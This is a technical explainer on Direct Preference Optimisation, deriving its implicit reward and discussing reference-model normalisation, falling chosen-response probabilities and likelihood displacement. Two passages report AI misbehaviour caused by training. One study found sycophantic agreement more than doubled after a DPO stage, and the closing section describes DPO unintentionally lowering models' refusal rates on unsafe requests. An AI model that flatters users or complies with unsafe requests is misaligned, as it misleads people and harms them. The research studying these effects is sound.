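# Direct Preference Optimisation: its relation to reinforcement learning and the implicit reward it learns

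## Preference data, reward models and the two training routes

Direct Preference Optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons, each made up of a prompt, two responses and a label showing which response is better. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proposed it as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), then the most successful way of using such comparisons. RLHF first trains a separate network to score responses. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its actions, to train the language model to produce responses that score highly. DPO skips both steps and trains the language model directly on the comparisons. Both methods start from the same kind of data, the same statistical model of preference and the same mathematical goal.

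### The language model as a policy

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Drawing one, appending it and repeating the step produces a response. In reinforcement learning a policy, written π, is a rule that gives each possible action a probability, and a language model fits that definition in two ways. Each token can count as an action, with the prompt and the tokens already written as the state in which the policy acts. Alternatively the whole response y can count as a single action taken in answer to the prompt x. The two descriptions agree, because the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

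π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) · π(y₂ | x, y₁) · π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

According to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024), RLHF usually optimises token by token, although the response is scored only once it is complete, while standard DPO compares entire responses.

The definitions below use a toy example. The prompt is "Is 91 a prime number?" The model begins with "No" (probability 0.6) or "Yes" (probability 0.4). After "No" it gives a reason, which is right (7 × 13) half the time and wrong (3 × 31) the other half. After "Yes" it stops. Each reason counts as one token. The three possible responses are "No" with the right reason (probability 0.3), "No" with the wrong reason (0.3) and "Yes" (0.4).

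Before either route, developers usually apply supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to the pretrained model, which has learned only to continue text of all kinds. SFT trains it on examples of good responses, raising the probability of each token in them. A frozen copy of the fine-tuned model normally becomes the reference model, π_ref. Preference training starts from the fine-tuned model and uses π_ref to measure how far the model has moved from that starting point.

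### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

A preference pair is a prompt x with two responses, one marked chosen (y_c) and the other rejected (y_r). In the classic setup, the SFT model writes both responses and a human labeller picks the better one. Rafailov and colleagues observe that relative judgements are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. Lambert says in *Lecture 6* of a course on training models from feedback that most modern DPO uses labels from a strong language model rather than a human.

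A pair records an order and no amount. To get from orders to scores, both routes lean on the Bradley-Terry model, which supposes that every response has a hidden reward r(x, y), a single number for how good it is, and that the chance of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(y_c preferred to y_r | x) = exp r(x, y_c) / (exp r(x, y_c) + exp r(x, y_r)) = σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r))

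Here σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Suppose that in the toy case the right reason has reward 3, the wrong reason 1 and "Yes" 0. A labeller then prefers the right reason to the wrong one with probability σ(2), about 0.88, and the wrong reason to "Yes" with probability σ(1), about 0.73. If two answers have equal rewards, the labeller prefers each with probability 0.5. This is a strong assumption. For instance, it rules out a group of labellers who mostly prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, because A would need a higher reward than B, B a higher reward than C, and C a higher reward than A.

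### The RLHF route

RLHF fits the hidden reward first. The usual explicit reward model is a copy of the SFT model with one linear layer on top, which converts the network's final internal state into a single score r_φ(x, y), where φ stands for the network's adjustable parameters. Training minimises a logistic loss over the dataset of pairs:

L(φ) = −E[ log σ(r_φ(x, y_c) − r_φ(x, y_r)) ]

E denotes the average over the pairs. If the network scores the chosen response 2 points above the rejected one, the pair contributes about 0.13 to the loss. If it scores the rejected response 2 points higher instead, the pair contributes about 2.13, so most of the correction comes from pairs that the network orders wrongly.

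The second stage trains the policy to score highly without moving far from the reference model. The measure of distance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y | x) · log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

In words: take a response that the policy might produce, ask how many times more probable it is under the policy than under the reference model, take the logarithm, and average over the policy's own responses. The result is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The goal of the second stage, the KL-regularised objective, is then

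maximise over π: E[ r_φ(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

with prompts x from the dataset and responses y from the policy itself. The coefficient β sets how strongly the reference model holds the policy back. Suppose training raises the probability of "No" in the toy case from 0.6 to 0.9 and leaves the reasons evenly split. Expected reward goes up from 1.2 to 1.8, and the KL divergence from the reference model is about 0.23 (with natural logarithms). At β = 1 the move pays, since it gains 0.6 and costs 0.23. At β = 5 it costs about 1.13 and the policy does better to stay where it was.

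Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, so a policy that moves far from such text can get high scores that are a poor measure of quality. Without the penalty, the policy may also converge on a few high-scoring answers.

Ordinary gradient descent cannot optimise this objective directly, because generating text involves sampling discrete tokens and gradients cannot pass through the sampling step. RLHF therefore samples responses, scores them and adjusts the policy by reinforcement learning, classically with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). According to Xiao and colleagues, classic RLHF holds four models in memory at once, compared with two for DPO.

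### The DPO route

DPO starts from the same pairs and the same reference model and minimises a single loss over the policy's own parameters:

L_DPO = −E[ log σ( β log( π(y_c | x) / π_ref(y_c | x) ) − β log( π(y_r | x) / π_ref(y_r | x) ) ) ]

For each pair, the training program runs both responses through the policy and the reference model, then combines the four resulting log-probabilities as in the formula. It does not sample new text, and no reward model scores the responses. At the start the policy equals the reference model, so both log-ratios are zero and every pair contributes log 2, about 0.69. The loss falls as the policy raises the log-probability of the chosen response, relative to the reference model, by more than that of the rejected one. In the toy case, if the right reason is chosen and "Yes" is rejected, the shift of "No" from 0.6 to 0.9 lowers that pair's loss to about 0.61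 at β = 0.1. Because the reference model never changes, a developer can compute its log-probabilities once and store them, which Lambert estimates cuts peak memory by about half. The formula has the same form as the reward model's loss, with β times a log-ratio in place of each reward. Rafailov and colleagues derived this substitution from the KL-regularised objective and the Bradley-Terry model.

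### Reward, value, Q and advantage

People use four terms from reinforcement learning when they argue about what DPO has learned. The toy case shows how the terms differ, and it leaves out the KL penalty and any discount on later rewards.

The reward is 3 for "No" with the right reason, 1 for "No" with the wrong reason and 0 for "Yes", and it is given only after the final token. The value function V is the total future reward expected from a given point onward if the policy stays the same. Before the first token, V is 0.3 × 3 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 1.2. Once the model has written "No", V is 2, the average of 3 and 1, because the two reasons are equally likely.

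The Q-function gives the expected total future reward after taking a particular action at a particular point. At the first token, Q is 2 for "No" and 0 for "Yes". The advantage is Q minus V, which measures how much better an action is than the average future reward under the policy from that point. It is +0.8 for "No" and −1.2 for "Yes". These sum to zero when weighted by the policy's probabilities, as the advantages at any point always do. At the second token, the right reason has an advantage of 3 − 2 = +1 and the wrong reason has an advantage of −1.

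For the response with the right reason, the two advantages add up to 1.8, which is its reward minus the value at the start. Treating the whole response as one action gives the same figure in a single step, since Q is then the reward. The token-level account also divides the credit between "No" and the reason that follows it.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) lists confusing reward with value first among its practical pitfalls. In the example, the values depend on the policy but the rewards do not. When the probability of "No" rises to 0.9, V at the start rises from 1.2 to 1.8, although the reward for each response stays the same.

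### Where developers use DPO

Lambert, in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, dates DPO's spread to Zephyr-β, an open model of October 2023, which Llama 3 Instruct and others followed. In recipes published in 2025 and 2026, DPO is mostly one of several training stages, often alongside reinforcement learning. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, describe a family of fully open models trained with SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with mainly checkable rewards. The preference pairs for the reasoning models have little to do with human taste, because a 32-billion-parameter model wrote the chosen responses and a 0.6-billion-parameter model wrote the rejected ones. Further SFT on the larger model's responses made Olmo worse, but training on the contrast between the two models' responses still improved it. *Thomson* (2026) also puts DPO before reinforcement learning, as a less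 resource-intensive way to teach output formats and the model's identity. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) reports over 100,000 pairs aimed at writing, instruction following and safety.

Other developers use an online variant, in which the current policy generates responses during training and a second model ranks them. *Ministral 3* (2026) applies it after SFT in the instruct models and after reinforcement learning in the reasoning models. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) compares online DPO with offline DPO, which uses a fixed dataset, starting from the same 8-billion-parameter SFT model. Online training raised the score on IFEval, a test of instruction following, from 80.2 to 86.1, while offline training lowered it slightly to 80.0. The online variant needs a judge or reward model again, so it loses part of the saving that the original method offered.

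Lambert, a core contributor to Olmo 3, finds that DPO seldom comes up at the frontier. He hypothesises that this is because DPO produces a solid model but not the best one, and most large laboratories have the engineers to run methods with higher peak performance.

### Three questions about DPO

Rafailov and colleagues subtitled their paper "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model", and most of the disagreement about DPO concerns how literally to take that. One question is what reward the loss contains, and how much of it the trained model and the reference model determine. Another is whether DPO is an actor-critic method if one network is both policy and reward. Actor-critic methods are a kind of reinforcement learning that trains one part to act and another to estimate how good the actions are. There is also a practical question. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data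 via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model's rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled after the DPO stage, and that the increase lasted through the reinforcement learning that followed. Could a developer catch such an effect more easily in DPO's signal than in the scores of an explicit reward model?

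## How a reward function is derived from the DPO loss

The DPO loss replaces the reward in the reward model's loss with β times a log-ratio. Rafailov and colleagues justify this substitution in four steps. They find the best policy for a given reward, solve the resulting formula for the reward, insert that expression into the Bradley-Terry model, and fit a trainable policy to the labels. Each step needs its own assumptions, which limit what a developer may conclude from the derived reward.

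### The best policy for a given reward

Take one prompt x and treat the reward r(x, y) as given. Written out, the KL-regularised objective for that prompt is

Σ_y π(y | x) · [ r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) ]

The reward can go inside the logarithm, because r = β log exp(r/β). The objective then becomes

−β Σ_y π(y | x) · log( π(y | x) / ( π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) ) )

This is almost a KL divergence with a minus sign in front. The one obstacle is that the quantities π_ref · exp(r/β) do not add up to one over all responses. Their sum is the partition function,

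Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

and dividing by it gives a proper probability distribution:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The objective can be written in terms of π* as β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*). Z does not depend on π, and by Gibbs' inequality the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when π = π*. π* is therefore the unique optimal policy. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives the proof in this form.

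For example, a prompt might have three possible responses, A, B and C, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 under the reference model. If their true rewards are 0, ln 2 and ln 4, and β = 1, the exponentials of the rewards are 1, 2 and 4, so Z = 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.9.

| Response | Reference probability | True reward | Reference probability × exp(reward) | Optimal probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
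| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.263 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.693 | 0.6 | 0.316 |
| C | 0.2 | 1.386 | 0.8 | 0.421 |

The optimal policy scores ln 1.9, about 0.642, on the objective. A policy identical to the reference model would score 0.485. One that always answered C would receive the full reward of 1.386, but subtracting its KL divergence of 1.609 would leave a score of −0.223.

In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret the same formula as a rule for updating beliefs. The reference model is the prior, exp(r/β) acts as the evidence, and π* is the posterior. In the example, the prior odds of C against A are 0.4, and the evidence multiplies them by four to give posterior odds of 1.6. A smaller β gives the evidence more weight. At β = 0.1, the default of Rafailov and colleagues, the factor of four becomes 4¹⁰, about a million, and the probability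 of C rises to about 0.9985.

This step assumes that β is positive, that Z is finite, and that the reference model gives every response some probability, since no reward can raise a response's probability from zero. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, notes that Z is finite if the set of responses is finite or the reward has an upper bound, so a cap on response length is enough.

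The more demanding assumption is that the policy can be any distribution, with a separate probability for each response to each prompt. A neural network computes all its probabilities from one shared set of parameters, and Korbak and colleagues warn that such a network may be unable to represent the target distribution. They therefore distinguish between a developer choosing the wrong target and failing to reach the right one.

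### Solving for the reward

Taking logarithms of the formula for π* and rearranging gives the change of variables on which DPO rests:

r(x, y) = β log( π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β log Z(x)

The first term is the implicit reward, which is about −0.642 for A, 0.051 for B and 0.744 for C. Each value is too low by ln 1.9, but the differences between them are correct. C's reward is still higher than B's by ln 2 and higher than A's by ln 4.

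The step uses only algebra, but it holds only for a policy that is exactly optimal for r. Suppose a reinforcement learning run on the true rewards stopped early, leaving the policy with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The log-ratio for C would then exceed that for A by about 0.63, less than half the true gap of 1.386. The log-ratios would still be the policy's implicit rewards, but they would not match the rewards used to train it.

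The second term can't be computed in practice for a real language model, because Z adds up a term for every possible response. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible responses of 100 tokens. Rafailov and colleagues say that even estimating Z takes a lot of computation, which is why the closed form had been hard to use directly. *RLHF without RL*, from ICLR Blogposts, points out that the full reward stays intractable but differences between rewards are easy to compute, which is enough to rank responses or discard the worse ones.

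### From the reward to a loss

Differences are also all that the Bradley-Terry model needs. Putting the expression for r into it gives

P(y_c preferred to y_r | x) = σ( β log( π*(y_c | x) / π_ref(y_c | x) ) + β log Z(x) − β log( π*(y_r | x) / π_ref(y_r | x) ) − β log Z(x) )

and the two Z terms cancel, because both responses answer the same prompt. The true rewards in the example imply that labellers prefer C to A with probability σ(ln 4) = 0.8, and the implicit rewards give the same figure, since 0.744 − (−0.642) is again ln 4. The cancellation survives in the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to rankings of several responses, though Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, finds that version far less common in practice.

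The hidden reward of the Bradley-Terry model, which enters here, is the derivation's largest assumption about people.

Nobody has π* at this point, so the last step puts a trainable policy π_θ in its place, where θ stands for the network's parameters. Write the implicit reward of that policy as

r̂_θ(x, y) = β log( π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

Training then looks for the parameters that make the recorded labels most probable, which means minimising the DPO loss from the previous section, here in shorter notation:

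L_DPO(θ) = −E[ log σ( r̂_θ(x, y_c) − r̂_θ(x, y_r) ) ]

With unlimited comparisons among A, B and C, labelled at the Bradley-Terry rates, the DPO loss is lowest when the policy gives them probabilities of exactly 0.263, 0.316 and 0.421. This is the optimal policy, and DPO would find it without being given the rewards or Z.

That guarantee depends on the data, the network and the optimiser. The comparisons have to cover the responses, because labels on A and C alone would not determine the probability of B. The network has to be able to express the solution, and training has to find it. The labels must also contain the right amount of disagreement. If every labeller always preferred C to A, the loss would keep falling as the gap between them grew, so no finite gap would minimise it.

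Developers who reuse a public dataset often have no access to the model that wrote its responses, so they cannot use it as π_ref. Rafailov and colleagues suggest first fine-tuning a model on the chosen responses and using the result as π_ref, which narrows the mismatch between the reference model and the text in the pairs. They did this for their dialogue experiment, where the pairs came from an unidentified large model.

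### The gradient and its weight

The gradient of the loss shows what a training step does with a pair. The derivative of −log σ(u) with respect to u is −σ(−u). Here u is the chosen response's implicit reward minus the rejected one's, and the reference model's terms in u are constants, so they vanish on differentiation. The result is

∇L_DPO(θ) = −β E[ σ( r̂_θ(x, y_r) − r̂_θ(x, y_c) ) · ( ∇ log π_θ(y_c | x) − ∇ log π_θ(y_r | x) ) ]

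Gradient descent moves against this direction, so the second factor pushes the log-probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected response down. However, only the gap between them is certain to affect the loss. Lambert reports that in practice the probabilities of both responses can fall, with the rejected one falling further.

The first factor, the weight, is the logistic function of the rejected response's implicit reward minus the chosen one's. It equals the probability, under the current implicit reward, that the rejected response is preferred. The weight is 0.5 for every pair at the start of training. It falls to 0.2 when the chosen response's implicit reward is higher by ln 4, and rises to 0.8 when it is lower by the same amount.

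The weight also lets training settle at the optimal policy. Suppose four of five comparisons between A and C favour C and one favours A, as the true rewards predict. At the optimal policy, the four comparisons favouring C each have weight 0.2, for a total of 0.8. The one favouring A has weight 0.8 in the opposite direction, so the gradient is zero. With equal weights, the gradient would always favour C, and the probability of A would keep shrinking indefinitely.

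Rafailov and colleagues tried such an unweighted method, called unlikelihood training, which raises the log-probability of chosen responses and lowers that of rejected ones. Its summaries of Reddit posts consisted of little more than the word "when" repeated dozens of times. They attribute this to the unconstrained lowering of probabilities. The gradient formula supports that explanation, because π_ref appears only in the weight, so removing the weight also removes the only term that ties the policy to the reference model.

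A training program has to compute the implicit rewards to get the loss, so it can report them without extra computation. Rafailov and colleagues' published code returns β times the log-ratio for each response alongside the loss, and the version in Lambert's book returns these values separately for the chosen and rejected responses. Anyone who runs DPO this way therefore has a record of the implicit reward on the training pairs.

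### Where the closed form came from

Little of the algebra was new in 2023. In *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems*, Todorov studied a controller that can change a system's transition probabilities, at a cost equal to the KL divergence between the new probabilities and the old ones. The optimal probability of each transition is proportional to the old one times exp(−v), where v is the expected future cost from the state the system lands in. This has the same form as π*, with the reference model's probabilities in place of the old ones and reward in place of negative cost.

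Dymetman traces the formula to researchers in several fields who found it more or less separately. Kappen derived related results in 2005 using path integrals, a technique from physics. Ziebart derived the form for maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which rewards a policy for staying random and corresponds to a uniform reference distribution. The soft actor-critic method later applied the idea to deep reinforcement learning. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, showed that maximum-entropy reinforcement learning is exactly equivalent to probabilistic inference when an action always has the same result. Text generation meets that condition, since appending a given token to a given text always produces the same new text. In Dymetman's account, researchers who fine-tuned language models largely rediscovered these results.

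The step from policy back to reward also has a forerunner in inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to work out a reward, or a cost, from an expert's behaviour. Dvijotham and Todorov (2010), in *Inverse Optimal Control with Linearly-Solvable MDPs*, observed that earlier methods solved the full control problem again for every guess at the cost. Their own method instead fits the value function to the expert's observed moves, then computes both the policy and the cost from explicit formulas. DPO similarly fits the policy and then computes the reward from it.

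They also showed that the maximum-entropy method of Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, solves a special case of their problem, where all next states are equally likely in the uncontrolled system. The bottleneck in that method was recomputing a partition function at every step of the fit. DPO avoids this computation because its data are comparisons. Two responses to the same prompt share a single partition function, Z, which cancels, whereas an expert's behaviour has to be compared with everything the expert could have done. The useful new step by Rafailov and colleagues was combining the old closed form with pairwise preferences. The derivation is short, yet this took almost four years after RLHF first appeared. The only explanation suggested in ICLR Blogposts is that researchers were too busy improving a method that already worked.

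### Three meanings of "the model is a reward model"

The subtitle of the DPO paper can be read as three claims of very different strength. The weakest is that any two language models define a reward. For any policy π, and any reference model π_ref that gives every response some probability, the reward can be defined as r = β log(π/π_ref). Then exp(r/β) is π/π_ref, Z is the sum of π over all responses, which is 1, and the optimal policy for this reward is π itself. This holds however π was produced, even if nobody expressed any preference. For example, if the reference probabilities for A, B and C are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, made-up probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 are optimal for rewards of −0.916, 0 and 0.916 at β = 1.

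Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues used this general fact in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* (2023). One of the models they computed implicit rewards from was Vicuna, a version of Llama fine-tuned on people's conversations with ChatGPT, without any preference training. They added the log-ratio between a small fine-tuned model and its small base model to the log-probabilities of a much larger base model. Averaged over three model families and two datasets, this produced nearly 70% of the gain in factual accuracy between the small fine-tuned model and the large fine-tuned one, as judged by GPT-4. The log-ratio records what fine-tuning changed in one model and can be applied to another, and it can legitimately be called a reward, but that name is not evidence that it measures quality.

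The theorem guarantees only that there is some reward for which the fine-tuned model is optimal, and this would hold even for a model fine-tuned on gibberish. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) cites the same result and concludes that models trained with SFT or DPO can both be regarded as implicitly learning the reward embedded in their dataset. That conclusion does not follow for SFT, which raises the probability of the responses in its data without comparing them with worse ones.

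The second claim is that DPO fits the score to preferences. Its loss is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss for a reward model, with r̂_θ as the model. Lambert thinks this is often misunderstood because DPO looks like a method for training a policy directly, and insists that it "is learning a reward model at its core". The derivation supports this. Rafailov and colleagues also prove that every Bradley-Terry reward has an equivalent in log-ratio form, so using that form does not limit which preferences the model can fit. As with any reward model, whether the score from a particular training run ranks new responses well has to be tested empirically.

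The derivation does not support the strongest claim, that the score recovers what people value. The Bradley-Terry step assumes that the labellers share a hidden reward, and no later step tests that assumption. The 80% of labels that favour C over A could arise because every labeller values C more by ln 4 but picks A one time in five through noise. They could also arise because four fifths of the labellers always prefer C and one fifth always prefer A. DPO learns the same gap of ln 4 in both cases, but in the second the gap reflects the size of the majority, not any individual's values.

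Two randomly chosen labellers would agree 68% of the time whether they share a common reward with noise or come from a split population. Korbak and colleagues quote the same rate for a well-known study of summarisation. In the DPO paper's human evaluation, raters agreed on 65% of comparisons between DPO and PPO summaries, and on 87% when one set came from a much weaker setting of PPO. Agreement rates like these fit either explanation.

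Korbak and colleagues add that the wording of the guidelines, the choice of annotators and their pay all shape the reward, and that crowdworkers recruited in one or two regions may not represent people elsewhere. Their point concerns explicit reward models, but DPO trains on the same labels and so has the same problem. Many current datasets reflect human values even less. In the Olmo 3 pairs described earlier, "chosen" means that the larger of two models wrote the response, so a reward that fit the pairs perfectly would measure resemblance to the larger model's output.

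Rafailov and colleagues ran one experiment in which they knew the true reward, because they had picked it themselves. They used a sentiment classifier to label pairs of film reviews, always marking the review it rated more positive as the chosen one. They measured how much classifier reward the trained policy earned, but not how closely the implicit reward matched the classifier's scores. A close match would have been hard to expect, because the labels recorded which review scored higher but not by how much.

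## What the implicit reward leaves undetermined

Preference labels carry no information about the overall level of the rewards behind them. If the reward for every response to a prompt rose by 10 points, labellers would make the same choices. DPO still gives each response a definite score, so something other than the labels has to fix the level.

### Equivalent rewards and the normalisation condition

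Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent if they differ by a function of the prompt alone:

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + f(x)

The shift f(x) can vary from prompt to prompt, but it must be the same for every response to a given prompt. Equivalent rewards give the same preference probabilities under the Bradley-Terry model and its extension to rankings (Lemma 1 of the DPO paper), because f(x) cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from another's. They also have the same optimal policy under the KL-regularised objective (Lemma 2). Adding f(x) to the reward multiplies every term π_ref · exp(r/β) and the sum of these terms, Z, by exp(f(x)/β), so the ratio of each term to Z stays the same.

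In the three-response example, adding 10 to the rewards of A, B and C would change neither the 80% preference for C over A nor any of the optimal probabilities.

By Theorem 1, every class of equivalent rewards contains one of the form β log(π/π_ref), provided β is positive and π_ref gives every response some probability. Subtracting β log Z(x) from any reward in the class produces a reward of this form. The result is equivalent to the original because Z depends only on the prompt, and it equals β log(π*/π_ref) by the change of variables.

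A further proposition shows that each class has only one such member. Suppose it had two, belonging to policies π and π′ and differing by f(x). Then π′ would equal π · exp(f(x)/β) for every response. Both sets of probabilities add up to one, so exp(f(x)/β) must be 1 and f(x) must be 0. The implicit reward is therefore the one member of its class that satisfies the normalisation condition

Σ_y π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) = 1

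This is a convention, and others would work as well. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) describes two others, setting the reward of one anchor action to zero and making the rewards in each state sum to zero. For A, B and C, anchoring on A gives 0, 0.693 and 1.386, the zero-sum rule gives −0.693, 0 and 0.693, and DPO's rule gives −0.642, 0.051 and 0.744. The gaps between the rewards are the same under all three.

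### Scores for different prompts

The implicit reward equals the true reward minus β log Z(x), so its zero point depends on the prompt. Rafailov and colleagues interpret β log Z(x) as a soft value function of the reference model, which is a kind of average of the rewards its responses would earn, weighted towards the higher ones. The implicit reward therefore measures how a response compares with what the reference model tends to write for that prompt. A mediocre answer to a prompt that the reference model handles badly can score higher than a good answer to a prompt it handles well.

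*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) illustrates the effect with a numerical example. The prompt is an engine's mileage, the responses are to keep the engine or replace it, and β is 0.5.

| Mileage | Action | True reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Keep | 1.0 | 0.239 |
| Low | Replace | −0.5 | −1.261 |
| High | Keep | 0.2 | 0.301 |
| High | Replace | −0.5 | −0.399 |

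Keeping a low-mileage engine is worth far more than keeping a high-mileage one, yet its implicit reward is lower. Replacing the engine has the same true reward at both mileages, but its implicit reward differs greatly between them. Within each mileage, however, the gap in implicit reward between keeping and replacing equals the gap in true reward (1.5 and 0.7).

A developer can therefore use implicit rewards to rank several responses to one prompt, or to compare the chosen-rejected gap on one prompt with the gap on another. But filtering a mixed dataset with a single reward cutoff would partly select for prompts on which the reference model was weak. An explicit reward model has a similar problem. Its loss also depends only on differences between rewards for responses to the same prompt, so the preference labels do not determine the overall level of its rewards on each prompt. That level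 depends on the network's shared parameters and any centring that developers apply afterwards. Comparing individual rewards across prompts properly would require outside information, such as a response known to be equally good on every prompt.

### Why the scores of chosen responses can fall

The normalisation condition also restricts the average score. Averaged over responses from the reference model, the implicit reward is

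Σ_y π_ref(y | x) · β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) = −β Σ_y π_ref(y | x) · log( π_ref(y | x) / π(y | x) ) = −β KL(π_ref ‖ π)

This KL divergence has its arguments in the opposite order from the one in the training objective. Because a KL divergence is never negative, the average implicit reward under the reference model is never positive, and it is zero only if the policy is identical to the reference model. In the three-response example, this average is 0.5 × (−0.642) + 0.3 × 0.051 + 0.2 × 0.744, or about −0.157. Averaging over the optimal policy's responses gives β KL(π ‖ π_ref), which is also never negative and is about +0.161 in the example.

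In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) use this identity to explain why the probabilities of chosen responses often fall during DPO. All scores start at zero, so any change in the policy lowers their average over the reference model's responses. But this average can fall without lowering the scores of the chosen responses. In the three-response example, if pairs of different responses are drawn from the reference model and labelled at the Bradley-Terry rates, the chosen responses have an average score of about +0.16 at the optimal policy, and the rejected ones about −0.26.

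Their argument also relies on the common practice of fine-tuning on the chosen responses before DPO. If the reference model matched the distribution of chosen responses exactly, their average score would be −β KL(π_ref ‖ π), and it would have to fall. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on Reddit summaries and found the expected pattern. With fine-tuning first, the chosen and rejected scores both declined while the gap between them grew. Without it, the chosen scores stayed above zero. No real reference model matches the chosen responses exactly, so the argument explains why their scores tend to fall but doesn't guarantee it in every run.

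The fall can be large. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) trained GPT-2 Medium on 100 pairs for 1,000 epochs, a deliberately extreme amount of repetition. The average log-probability of the chosen responses fell from −247.2 to −308.3, and that of the rejected responses fell from −258.9 to −436.9. In the vision-language experiments of *ACPO* (2026), the chosen responses' implicit reward under standard DPO rose briefly and then declined.

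If both responses in a pair lose probability, other responses must gain it. As *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) points out, the DPO loss does not determine which ones. Suppose, in the three-response example, that the data compare only A and C. The optimal probabilities of 0.263, 0.316 and 0.421 for A, B and C minimise the loss, but so do 0.026, 0.932 and 0.042, because C is 1.6 times as probable as A in both cases. The second policy gives B an implicit reward of about 1.13, the highest of the three, although B appears in none of the comparisons.

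In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) prove that exactly the same DPO loss can be derived from a KL-regularised objective whose penalty covers only responses in the dataset. The loss is therefore compatible with either a penalty on all drift or a penalty on drift within the data alone. Under the second objective, if some response outside the data has a reward at least as high as those inside it, the optimal policy gives each response in the data at most 1/e, or 37%, of its reference probability. This corresponds to an implicit reward of −β or lower. The condition is easy to meet when the data contain two responses per prompt. The proof establishes that the loss permits such a policy, but not that training reaches it.

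Their remedy, SquaredPO, replaces the KL divergence with a penalty that is smallest when a response's probability is unchanged. In the resulting loss, the coefficient on each log-ratio is β divided by π/π_ref, so it grows as a response loses probability. When Llama-3-8B-Instruct was trained on Reddit summaries for four epochs, SquaredPO reduced the fall in probability and performed competitively with DPO.

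### Likelihood displacement

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (*Unintentional Unalignment*, 2024) studied which responses gain the lost probability. They define likelihood displacement as a fall in the average log-probability of the preferred responses while the loss also falls. They call it benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the preferred ones, and catastrophic if those responses are much worse.

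Researchers had previously attributed the fall in the preferred response's probability to limited model capacity, long responses or conflicts between training examples. To rule these out, Razin and colleagues trained on one prompt at a time, with one-token answers. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to reply whether it agreed. They fine-tuned three models on the preferred tokens, ran DPO on a randomly chosen prompt, and repeated this ten times for each pair of preferred and dispreferred tokens. For every pair they report, the average probability of the preferred token fell by at least 0.21 at some point in training.

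When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", its probability for "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but much of the lost probability went to variants such as lower-case "yes". When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", its probability for "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained the most probability. OLMo-1B had learned to rank "No" above "Never", but its implicit reward for the opposite answer, "Yes", was positive because "Yes" had become more probable than under the reference model.

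This happens because of how a language model computes probabilities. It assigns each token a vector, and a token's probability rises with the inner product between that vector and the model's internal state. When the two responses are single tokens, DPO pushes the internal state in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the dispreferred token's vector. If the two tokens have similar meanings, the subtraction cancels much of what their vectors share, and the remainder can point towards a token with an unrelated or opposite meaning.

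For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a measure they call the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES):

CHES(y_c, y_r) = ⟨H_c, H_r⟩ − ‖H_c‖²

H_c and H_r are the sums of the model's internal states over the tokens of the chosen and rejected responses, and the angle brackets denote an inner product. A higher score means the two responses are more similar. When models were trained on groups of 512 pairs with different CHES scores, groups with higher scores had larger falls in the chosen responses' log-probability, without exception. In the lowest-scoring groups, the chosen responses became more probable. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict the effect.

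They then had Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct each write two responses to every prompt in a set of unsafe requests. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not. The researchers marked refusals as preferred, and used a reward model to choose when both responses had the same label. Over 70% of the pairs contained two refusals. DPO on these pairs reduced Gemma's refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%, with similar falls on test prompts. The data contained no incentive to comply, so a trade-off with helpfulness does not explain the result.

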